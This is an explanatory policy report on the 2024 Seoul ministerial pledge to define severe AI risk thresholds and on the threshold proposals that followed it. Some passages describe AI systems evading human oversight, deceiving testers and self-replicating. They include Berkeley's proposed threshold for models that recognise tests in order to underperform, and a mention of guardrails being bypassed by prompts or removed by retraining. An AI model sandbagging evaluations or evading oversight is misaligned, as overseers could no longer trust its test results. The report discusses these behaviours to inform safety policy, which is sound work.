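# What became of the Seoul pledge by governments to define severe AI risk thresholds

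## The Seoul pledge of May 2024 and what keeping it would have required

The Seoul pledge is a short paragraph that ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence. In it they planned to define the threshold at which frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would pose severe risks. A threshold is a point fixed in advance, above which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

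Twenty months after Seoul, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of these thresholds. The ministers' written pledge demanded less than that, so the finding doesn't settle whether they kept it. That depends on what they promised, which was much less than the press coverage suggested.

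### What the ministers signed

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed a meeting at Bletchley Park in England the previous November, where 28 countries and the EU had signed a general declaration on AI safety. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three documents from Seoul: a declaration and an annex from the leaders of ten countries and the EU on the first day, and a statement from a larger group of ministers on the second. The pledge is paragraph W3 of the ministers' statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

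The signatories were:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU
- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
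- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

China joined the talks but did not sign, as The Independent reported.

The ministers began W3 by acknowledging that they needed more data on certain risks and "proactive measures" based on what they already knew. In the pledge that follows, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society groups and academics. Together they would work out the thresholds at which frontier AI's level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and define the capabilities "that could pose severe risks". A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The target date applies only to "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit.

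The ministers only hoped to have proposals before Paris. No government promised a finished threshold by February 2025 or any other date. The wording is also slightly ambiguous, since "in advance of" could mean that somebody would write the proposals before Paris, or that governments would have considered them by then.

The verb "plan" in the pledge looks weak next to others in the same document. In the paragraph just before it, the ministers "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk, and elsewhere they "are committed" to promoting AI education. The scientific report also had a chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat in Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The ministers named no chair or secretariat for the thresholds, nor any meeting at which someone would present a draft.

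Some of this softness is ordinary diplomatic drafting. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department tells negotiators to avoid "agree" and "undertake" in texts that they do not mean to be legally binding, and suggests phrases such as "intend to". Australia, another signatory, also treats "agree" as denoting a treaty, according to *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from its foreign ministry, DFAT. The word does not appear in the Seoul statement. The State Department adds that a non-binding document can still carry significant moral or political weight, so W3's signatories were not necessarily free to forget it, even though its verbs show that it created no legal duty.

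### How the pledge grew in the retelling

On the day of signing, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Both "agreeing" and "shared" go beyond W3. The ministers wrote as a joint "we", which makes a common set of thresholds the natural reading, but they never wrote that the same thresholds would apply in all 27 countries. The next paragraph of the release used softer wording, describing an "ambition of developing proposals".

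A day later Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, went further and told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Identifying a threshold means finding out where risk becomes severe, which sounds like research, whereas setting one is a decision that normally has consequences for whoever crosses it. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines", though its reporter noted that the statement "lacked specificity".

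These versions are all plausible guesses at where the governments were heading. Anyone who judges the pledge by the headline will conclude that governments broke it, but they had not quite promised what the headline described.

### Two dangers and no level

The ministers came closest to explaining "severe" in three earlier paragraphs. In paragraph 1.2 they acknowledged a role for governments in identifying thresholds and listed factors an assessor might consider: what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards stand up to attack, how people might misuse it, where it is deployed, and how many people it reaches. They did not weight these factors or set a cut-off.

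In paragraph 1.3, the ministers wrote that severe risks could arise if a model were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. Paragraph 1.4 covers the danger of a model that is able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers did not present this list as complete, and it omits cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which feature in the safety frameworks that AI companies have published.

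"Meaningfully assist" shows the difficulty best. Everyone can see what the phrase is getting at, and nobody could use it to decide whether a particular model is over the line. A chemistry textbook assists. So does a search engine. To turn the phrase into a threshold, somebody would have to choose:

- whom the model is helping (a novice, or a trained biologist?)
- with which step of the work
- compared with what other sources of help
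- how large an improvement counts as meaningful

Two testers could run the same experiment, find that novices with a model finish a laboratory task somewhat more often than novices without one, and still disagree about whether the ministers would call the help meaningful, because paragraph 1.3 does not define how much help is enough.

Companies have the same trouble with a similar phrase, "meaningful uplift". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, concede that the phrase identifies a real concern about biological weapons, but object that it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. That objection seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to the ministers' wording. The ministers more or less conceded this in W3 by planning to define the dangerous capabilities, which would have been unnecessary if paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 had already defined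 them.

### "Severe" and "intolerable"

On 21 May, the day before the ministers signed, 16 companies made a parallel promise to publish safety frameworks before the French summit. Each framework would explain how the company tests for severe risks and what it does about them. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The text of the promise is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

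In the clause on thresholds, the companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The ministers had used similar wording, but their thresholds concerned how dangerous a model would be without appropriate safeguards. The companies' thresholds marked when they would refuse to accept a severe risk. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if the risk remaining after mitigation stayed below the threshold, and in the extreme case they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

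Suppose a model without safeguards could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent, but the finished product reliably refuses to. Under the ministers' wording, that model is probably past the severe-risk threshold however good the refusals are, while under the companies' wording, its developer may still release it if the refusals and other safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough. A government threshold of this sort would identify which models need serious protection, but not how much protection is enough. W3 contains nothing about what should happen when a model crosses the threshold.

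Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, drew this distinction precisely in the UK government press release. She described the companies' thresholds as ones "beyond which they won't release their models" and the countries' as marking "where risks become severe". Specialists have been less careful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the companies' clause on intolerable risk and then describes governments as intending to define "these thresholds". If the two kinds of threshold are merged in this way, governments would have to decide what society should accept, which is more than W3 requires.

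The companies also set themselves a standard that the ministers left out: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Their thresholds were to draw on input from "trusted actors", including each company's home government "as appropriate". Companies and governments were working towards the same summit, so the companies might have been able to build on government proposals if those had come early enough.

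### Four kinds of threshold

W3 does not specify what kind of threshold the ministers meant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written within weeks of the summit, distinguishes three kinds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers. Training compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it early, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

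A capability threshold is something a model can do, usually paired with the safeguards it then needs. For example, the AI company Magic set its threshold at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new "zero-days", which are software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Testers can examine capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well everyone else has prepared.

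A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points. This is the most principled kind of threshold, but it is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI with much confidence.

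A red line is a capability, behaviour or use considered unacceptable regardless of the safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, describes red lines as "non-negotiable prohibitions". One of its examples is an AI system copying itself without human approval.

The pledge best fits risk thresholds and capability thresholds, since it refers to a "level of risk" and promises to define dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold would be a weak way of keeping the pledge because it identifies neither a level of risk nor a capability. Red lines go beyond the pledge. The ministers wrote about risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", which implies that mitigations might make a model acceptable. The "red lines" in the Computer Weekly headline were therefore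 stricter than anything the ministers had planned.

### Four tests

Read closely, W3 gives four things to check.

1. **Did anyone write proposals?** A proposal has to put forward thresholds for frontier AI, and at least some of the signatory governments have to have had a hand in it. The ministers planned to collaborate with companies, civil society and academics, so a paper that academics wrote on their own wouldn't count.

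2. **Did governments consider the proposals before Paris?** This takes the stricter reading of "in advance of". It calls for some sign that the signatories discussed a text together before February 2025. A general conversation about AI risk is too little.

3. **Did governments identify any threshold?** The companies' standard is a fair one to borrow: an outsider should be able to tell whether a model has crossed the line. W3 has no deadline for this, so a threshold that governments agreed after Paris would still count, late. A threshold in one country's law would show that the job is possible, but it would fall short of what 27 countries and the EU planned to do together.

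4. **Did governments define the capabilities that could pose severe risks?** Repeating paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 is not enough. For weapons, a definition would have to replace "meaningfully assist" with an account of who gets the help, at which step, and how much better they do than they would without the model. For loss of control, it would have to describe what a model must do in a test before anyone concludes that it can evade oversight.

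## Preparatory work by governments and the OECD, May 2024 to January 2025

In the eight months after Seoul, official bodies asked experts how thresholds should work, agreed on what makes a good risk assessment, and helped AI companies write their own thresholds. None of this produced a government proposal for where to set a threshold. The most substantial part was a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the full results came out six months after the Paris summit.

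### Who had the task

No published document appears to have made anybody responsible for carrying out the Seoul pledge. In paragraph 1.6 of their statement, the AI Seoul Summit ministers gave their AI safety institutes the tasks of sharing best practices and datasets for evaluating models and collaborating on guidelines for safety testing, but not of defining thresholds. Better tests would help someone check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but somebody would still have to set that threshold.

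Three bodies worked on parts of the subject anyway: the OECD's secretariat, Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine of the signatory countries and the EU launched in November 2024. None of them represented all the signatories. India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, for instance, belonged to neither the OECD nor the Network.

### The OECD consultation and survey

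The OECD acted first, opening a public consultation on 26 July 2024. The launch notice, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, lists Seoul among several reasons for the work. It overstates the pledge, much as British ministers had, by describing 27 countries as having "committed to setting risk thresholds". The consultation's stated aim was the more modest one of building up knowledge and perspectives, and its results would feed "further research, analysis, and products" for policymakers and industry. The OECD did not promise a draft for governments to consider before Paris.

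At least one signatory government, Germany's, had some connection to the project. The secretariat launched the consultation on behalf of three co-chairs of an OECD expert group, one of whom, Michael Schönstein, was a senior official in the German chancellery. His role did not mean that Germany endorsed a threshold, and the notice carries the usual disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the OECD or its members.

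The consultation closed on 1 October with 45 participants. From mid-September to mid-October, the OECD and outside researchers also surveyed experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both. Of the 379 people invited to the survey, 268 came from the OECD's own network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. A total of 166 took part. About a quarter of those who gave their sector worked in the public sector, but they answered as experts rather than as national delegates, and anonymously by default.

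Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest mean score (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Respondents also wanted thresholds that authorities could enforce (1.46) and, less strongly, thresholds that were harmonised internationally (1.14).

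Respondents opposed letting companies alone set thresholds, an idea that scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Letting companies do it for now and governments later scored −1.03, and letting governments do it alone scored −0.42. Respondents supported a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). This fits the Seoul pledge well, since the ministers had planned to work with much the same groups. But someone would have to convene the panel, and in August 2025 Schuett and colleagues still listed a process for creating such panels as future work.

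Experts supported having capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), and were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28). They favoured extra scrutiny before release if a model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but the mean was 0.00 on whether crossing it should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral result mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk. Respondents also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13), which would seriously hinder any government that wanted to attach consequences to a threshold.

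The public consultation drew more detailed answers to six open questions, mostly about compute. Twenty-five participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, while 19 thought it was a useful early proxy for what a model can do. The most common position, held by 26 participants, was that compute thresholds should only supplement other kinds of threshold. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, though one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

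#### Private-sector respondents and everyone else

Schuett and colleagues also compared respondents from the private sector with all the others. These are the statements on which they report the clearest differences:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can obtain | −0.417 | 0.515 |
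| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.500 | 1.333 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

The pattern is roughly consistent with people in industry being warier of rules that bring in outside scrutiny, although both groups favoured notifying a public body. But the evidence is weak, because a few gaps this clear could appear by chance among 98 statements, and the private-sector group looks very small. All five of its means are multiples of 1/12 (−0.417 is −5/12, for example), which suggests the group may have included as few as 12 people.

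#### Evidence about thresholds, and no thresholds

Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". The sample was small and every question was optional. Respondents may have understood "enforceable" or "future-proof" in different ways, and the private and other sectors were not evenly represented. The paper's chart of the sample shows 116 people who finished the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171, not 166. The most important limit is that the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool for AI. Its 98 questions about how to design them may have implied that they are.

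A more basic problem for the Seoul pledge is that none of the survey's 98 statements proposed a level at which to set a threshold. They dealt with the design of thresholds, including who should set them, what they should measure and how many there should be. A government official could not learn from the scores how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The nearest thing to a list of actual thresholds in the white paper is a table of five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues took from a statement that Western and Chinese scientists had issued in March 2024, before the Seoul summit.

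The full results also came too late for governments, in a white paper dated August 2025. Officials could have seen preliminary findings earlier. The researchers presented some to the OECD's expert group on 14 November 2024, and the OECD presented the survey again at a side event in Paris, according to the programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025).

At the November meeting, which was not a drafting session either, some participants questioned when thresholds are appropriate at all, according to the OECD (2025) summary. They suggested that a speed limit works because danger rises substantially above a certain speed, and that some AI risks may not increase this way. Others distinguished measuring how risky a model is, which is a matter of evidence, from deciding how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement. This distinction helps explain why the OECD's work could not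 have fulfilled the pledge by itself. Researchers can help with the measuring, but somebody with authority must decide how much risk to tolerate, and none of the governments had asked the expert group to do so.

When the group discussed projects for 2025, one proposal was to look for "technically achievable and politically feasible" red lines in high-risk industries. The group settled instead on scenarios of how AI might develop, including an attempt to define possible future capabilities rigorously. This work overlaps with the pledge to define dangerous capabilities, but it was planned for 2025.

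### The safety institutes' joint statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had a better claim to act for governments. All ten of its founding members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) had signed the ministers' statement. The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which co-hosted the meeting, said that risk assessment was one of three priority topics and that members planned to discuss a roadmap towards the Paris summit.

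They published a two-page text on the subject, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). In it they agreed that a risk assessment should be:

- **actionable**, so that its results can directly inform the choice of safeguards
- **transparent** about methods and findings, as far as security and commercial secrecy allow
- **comprehensive**, covering a broad range of existing and potential harms
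- **multistakeholder**, drawing on industry, academia, civil society and government
- **iterative**, with repeat assessments before and after release
- **reproducible**, so that independent evaluators can check the results

The members mention thresholds once, under "actionable", where they suggest estimating risk against criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds". They add that an assessor can define risk tolerance in advance and illustrate it with example scenarios. This is sensible advice for someone about to write a threshold, but the members did not write one or commit to doing so.

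Each member would also "retain flexibility" over how it carried out its own risk assessments and weighed risks against benefits, within domestic and international frameworks. Two members could therefore follow all six principles and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model's risks were severe. Shared thresholds would have removed some of that flexibility.

The members presented their statement as a continuation of the Bletchley declaration and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the leaders' declaration. They also credited the OECD, the G7 and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They did not name the ministerial statement, the only document in which governments had said they would identify thresholds.

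The Network's practical work at the time was on other subjects. The funding that the Department of Commerce announced with the meeting, more than $11 million, was for research on synthetic content such as AI-generated images. British, American and Singaporean experts had led a first joint test of a model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages. They did not test whether the model could help with weapons or evade human control, the two dangers that ministers had described at Seoul. The exercise did show that small differences in method between testers could affect the results. If that is also true of tests for dangerous capabilities, laboratories in different countries could disagree about whether the same model had crossed a common threshold.

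### The International AI Safety Report

The ministers in Seoul had looked forward to a final scientific report on advanced AI before the French summit. Yoshua Bengio's team delivered the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. Kyle (2025), writing to a parliamentary committee as Britain's technology secretary, described it as the work of 100 experts, with an advisory panel representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

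Kyle's letter also makes clear that the report contained no policy recommendations. It was a "scientific evidence base", so it could inform governments' decisions about thresholds but was not where they would make them. Schuett and colleagues list it among the documents that show growing interest in thresholds, and cite it as consistent with the general approach of using capability thresholds to indicate when a model needs more safeguards. Governments would still have needed a second document setting out what they proposed to do with the evidence, and nobody had commissioned one.

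### The French programme

As host, France had power over the summit's agenda, and it built a large consultation around the event. The organisers set out five topics in a paper that the Council of the EU circulated: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, ran the preparations with five thematic envoys, who each worked with international contact groups to produce shared results.

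The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* reports that more than 800 people took part in the contact groups from the summer of 2024. There were also around 100 preparatory events worldwide, and IEU Monitoring (2025) reports five meetings with civil society, attended by more than 500 organisations. France had people, time and a structure for collecting proposals, which is more than the ministers had provided for thresholds at Seoul.

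Safety fell under trust, one of the five topics. The AI Action Summit press kit describes that track, under the envoy Guillaume Poupard, as concentrating on "science, solutions and standards". The track had a safety working group, whose chair helped introduce the OECD's session on thresholds in Paris. Defining thresholds had been a stated ambition of 27 countries and the EU, but it was now a matter for one working group in one track. Bouverot explained the change of emphasis in an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, saying that a focus on safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot" and that "we wanted something else".

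### Britain and its promise of binding rules

The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit and might have been expected to follow up on the pledge it had negotiated, lost an election six weeks later. In May, Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* had already raised the question of how a Labour government would reconcile its own AI policy with commitments made in the outgoing government's last days.

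The Labour government continued the work but focused it on companies. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, from September 2024, announced a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November to help developers carry out the promises they had made at Seoul. About 100 people were due to attend. The call for papers, in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, included the question "Who should set thresholds and why?" Ministers had appeared to answer that question in May, at least for thresholds of severe risk, by taking on the task themselves.

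The new government's plans also went well beyond the Seoul pledge. It promised to place "new, binding requirements" on the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a parliamentary answer from 15 January 2025. The proposals would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Such a law would almost certainly have needed some kind of threshold, if only to determine which companies it covered.

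The bill never came. A year later an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability, including for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied that his department "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other departments". He said the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed the weapons risks between them, but did not say that any of them had set a threshold. So even in one of the countries that hosted the Seoul summit, the department in charge of AI policy regarded the central example in the ministers' statement as the responsibility of other departments.

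When an MP asked in May 2026 where the AI bill was, the minister replied that 75% of a plan for economic opportunities had been delivered (Hansard). By October Andy Burnham was prime minister and Narayan was in the cabinet, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centres already stopped anyone building superintelligence in Britain. Breese quotes a lawyer who thought he was overstating the legal position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit rather than a ban.

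That month the government did seek the power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, through a clause it added to a cybersecurity bill (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Inspectors would still need to know which test results are too dangerous to accept.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee thought that government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide what risks society should accept.

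Less than three weeks later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He argued that no single country could pass one on its own and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials similarly feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models, which the companies provide voluntarily.

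## Methods proposed for setting severe-risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published a method for setting severe-risk thresholds in June 2024, and two other groups proposed thresholds before the Paris summit. None of this work was precise enough to copy into law, but ministers who wanted to carry out the Seoul pledge could have used it as a starting point for debate.

### From a tolerable risk to a dangerous capability

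The method that Koessler and colleagues recommend starts with the harm and works back to the model:

1. Someone chooses a limit, in the form of a probability that a harm of a given severity may not exceed over a stated period.
2. Analysts model the routes to that harm. For a biological attack, they would estimate how often people try, which steps an attacker has to complete, and how likely each step is to succeed with and without help from AI.
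3. They then derive the capability at which the limit would be passed, meaning the amount of help that would push the total risk over it, and choose tests that would reveal that much help.

The result is a capability threshold, derived from a risk threshold, that a company can check by testing its model. Because risk is hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now. Risk estimates could inform decisions more directly if they became more reliable.

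Their advice was mostly for companies, but they thought regulators were the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. The Seoul ministers could therefore have taken that first step themselves and left the other two to specialists.

Even the first step requires several choices besides the number itself. Raman and colleagues, drawing on Koessler's paper, note that a limit should be stricter when analysts have considered fewer scenarios and types of harm, presumably to allow for the dangers they left out. The period matters too, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a century. Ministers would also have had to say whether the limit applied to each model or to all models together. If ten developers each reached a limit of 1 in 10,000, the total risk to the public would be about 1 in 1,000.

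### Why the aviation figure transfers badly

The usual precedent is the American aviation standard of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Engineers can meet this standard by using redundant systems. Suppose an aircraft has three independent systems, any one of which can keep it flying, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance of all three failing in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure how often each system fails and multiply the probabilities, so they do not need to observe a billion hours of flying.

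American nuclear regulators used similar reasoning in their 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures and put a probability on each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, cites that study as an inspiration but explains why the technique is hard to apply to AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways their systems fail, while a general-purpose AI model can fail in many more ways that are harder to predict.

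Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack can also give the wrong answer, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so analysts who treat those two steps as independent will underestimate the chance that an attacker completes both.

The billion-hour figure is also a poor guide to weapons misuse. Flight-hours are a natural unit of exposure for aircraft, but chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because almost all conversations are harmless and the danger depends on the few people who want to hurt others. Aviation regulators do not handle deliberate attacks by counting failures per flight-hour either. According to Raman and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's work on misuse concentrates on access control, personnel screening and protection against unauthorised activity.

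### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose governments decide that AI may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that people make 0.5 serious attempts a year, or one every two years, and that AI does not change how often they try. The calculation is then:

permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success = permitted added risk per year ÷ attempts per year = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

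If an attempt had a 1% chance of success without AI, it could have at most a 1.02% chance with it.

The trouble is that nobody knows the number of attempts very well. Most plots never become public, and it is hard to say which of the others were serious. If the true figure could be ten times lower or ten times higher, the answer changes a great deal:

| Serious attempts per year | Permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success |
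|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.00002 |

Even with an agreed tolerable risk, the permitted rise varies by a factor of 100. A regulator who picked the middle row might be ten times too strict or too lax.

Uncertainty on this scale is plausible. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is 23 times the lower, and other experts still disputed the study's assumptions.

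The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that AI does not change the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an increase from 0.5 to 0.51 attempts a year would use up the whole allowance. A model could therefore exceed the limit by encouraging a few more people to try, without making any of them more competent.

No one could check the limit directly either. By the usual statistical conventions, an ordinary two-group trial would need about 4 million people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.02%, and those people would have to attempt terrorist attacks. Testers can only measure how much a model helps with individual steps, such as planning or laboratory work, and then estimate how that help changes the chance of a completed attack.

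### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to proposing numerical thresholds that ministers could have adopted. Their centre held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, released a first draft that month, and discussed it at an online workshop on 16 December. The revised paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, is dated February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. That version added the case studies that contain its main numerical thresholds, so officials preparing for Paris may not have seen them in time. People from governments attended the meetings but did not necessarily endorse the results.

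The paper covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination and job losses. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the basic test is whether a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. That phrase alone would be little better than the ministers' "meaningfully assist". But the Berkeley researchers go on to say what they mean by "substantially". A model is over the line if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

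- raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes non-experts at least halfway to expert performance, as long as the gain is at least 10 points

For example, if non-experts score 20 on a test and experts score 60, a model that raised non-experts' scores to 40 would cross the third of these thresholds.

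The figures would come from uplift studies, in which one group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts grade the plans. If the margin of error around the measured improvement includes the threshold, the Berkeley researchers want a larger study. This rule is useful because a developer could otherwise pass by running a test too small to show anything.

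Two of the researchers' design choices suit the Seoul pledge well. First, they would ignore a model's guardrails when applying some of the thresholds, because attackers can bypass guardrails with prompts or remove them with further training. The ministers' thresholds also concerned models without safeguards. Second, the researchers warn against comparing a new model only with existing ones, because if each release became the baseline for the next, the total danger could keep growing even if each increase looked small.

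The Berkeley researchers deliberately set their threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin of safety before a "severe" one. They say that 25 points roughly matches a warning level that the AI company Anthropic had used, and that Anthropic's higher level, at which a non-expert performs like an expert, is closer to "severe". Governments that adopted the Berkeley figures would have had an early warning, but would still have needed to decide where "severe" began.

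For loss of control, the paper focuses on models that deceive the people testing them. Its general threshold is a model that can do this "substantially and persistently". As a measurable substitute, it proposes treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that the model is safe. Guessing would score 50%. The reasoning is that a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it.

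The researchers admit that this threshold is much less reliable than the weapons one. A model could hide its awareness by answering at random, which would keep its score at 50% indefinitely. The score also depends on the tests, since clumsy and unrealistic ones are easier to spot. The researchers recommend that regulators rely mainly on the general threshold and treat the 60% figure as an illustration.

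Most of the other thresholds are vaguer. One for cyberattacks is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, and the one for the economy refers to "a substantial number of jobs". An example for misinformation uses "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. Berkeley's weapons threshold, however, specifies the step of the attack, the baseline for comparison and the size of the improvement, which covers most of what the ministers had left open. It does not specify whether the person being helped is a novice or an expert, and the researchers warn that the baselines for the two would differ widely.

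### The Centre for Future Generations' interim thresholds

The think tank Centre for Future Generations published *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, by Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan. The paper is undated, but it describes the Paris summit as upcoming and links to a news report from 18 September 2024, so it must have appeared in the five months before the summit. Behrens and Özcan quoted the Seoul pledge and asked governments to act on it.

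They proposed that countries agree at Paris on interim thresholds based on three capabilities:

- helping with biosynthesis, the making of biological material
- self-replication
- altering and improving the model's own code

They would combine these with an upper limit on training compute. They did not choose a figure, but cited the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order as precedents. Experts would then turn the descriptions into measurable benchmarks where possible, and later summits would revise them.

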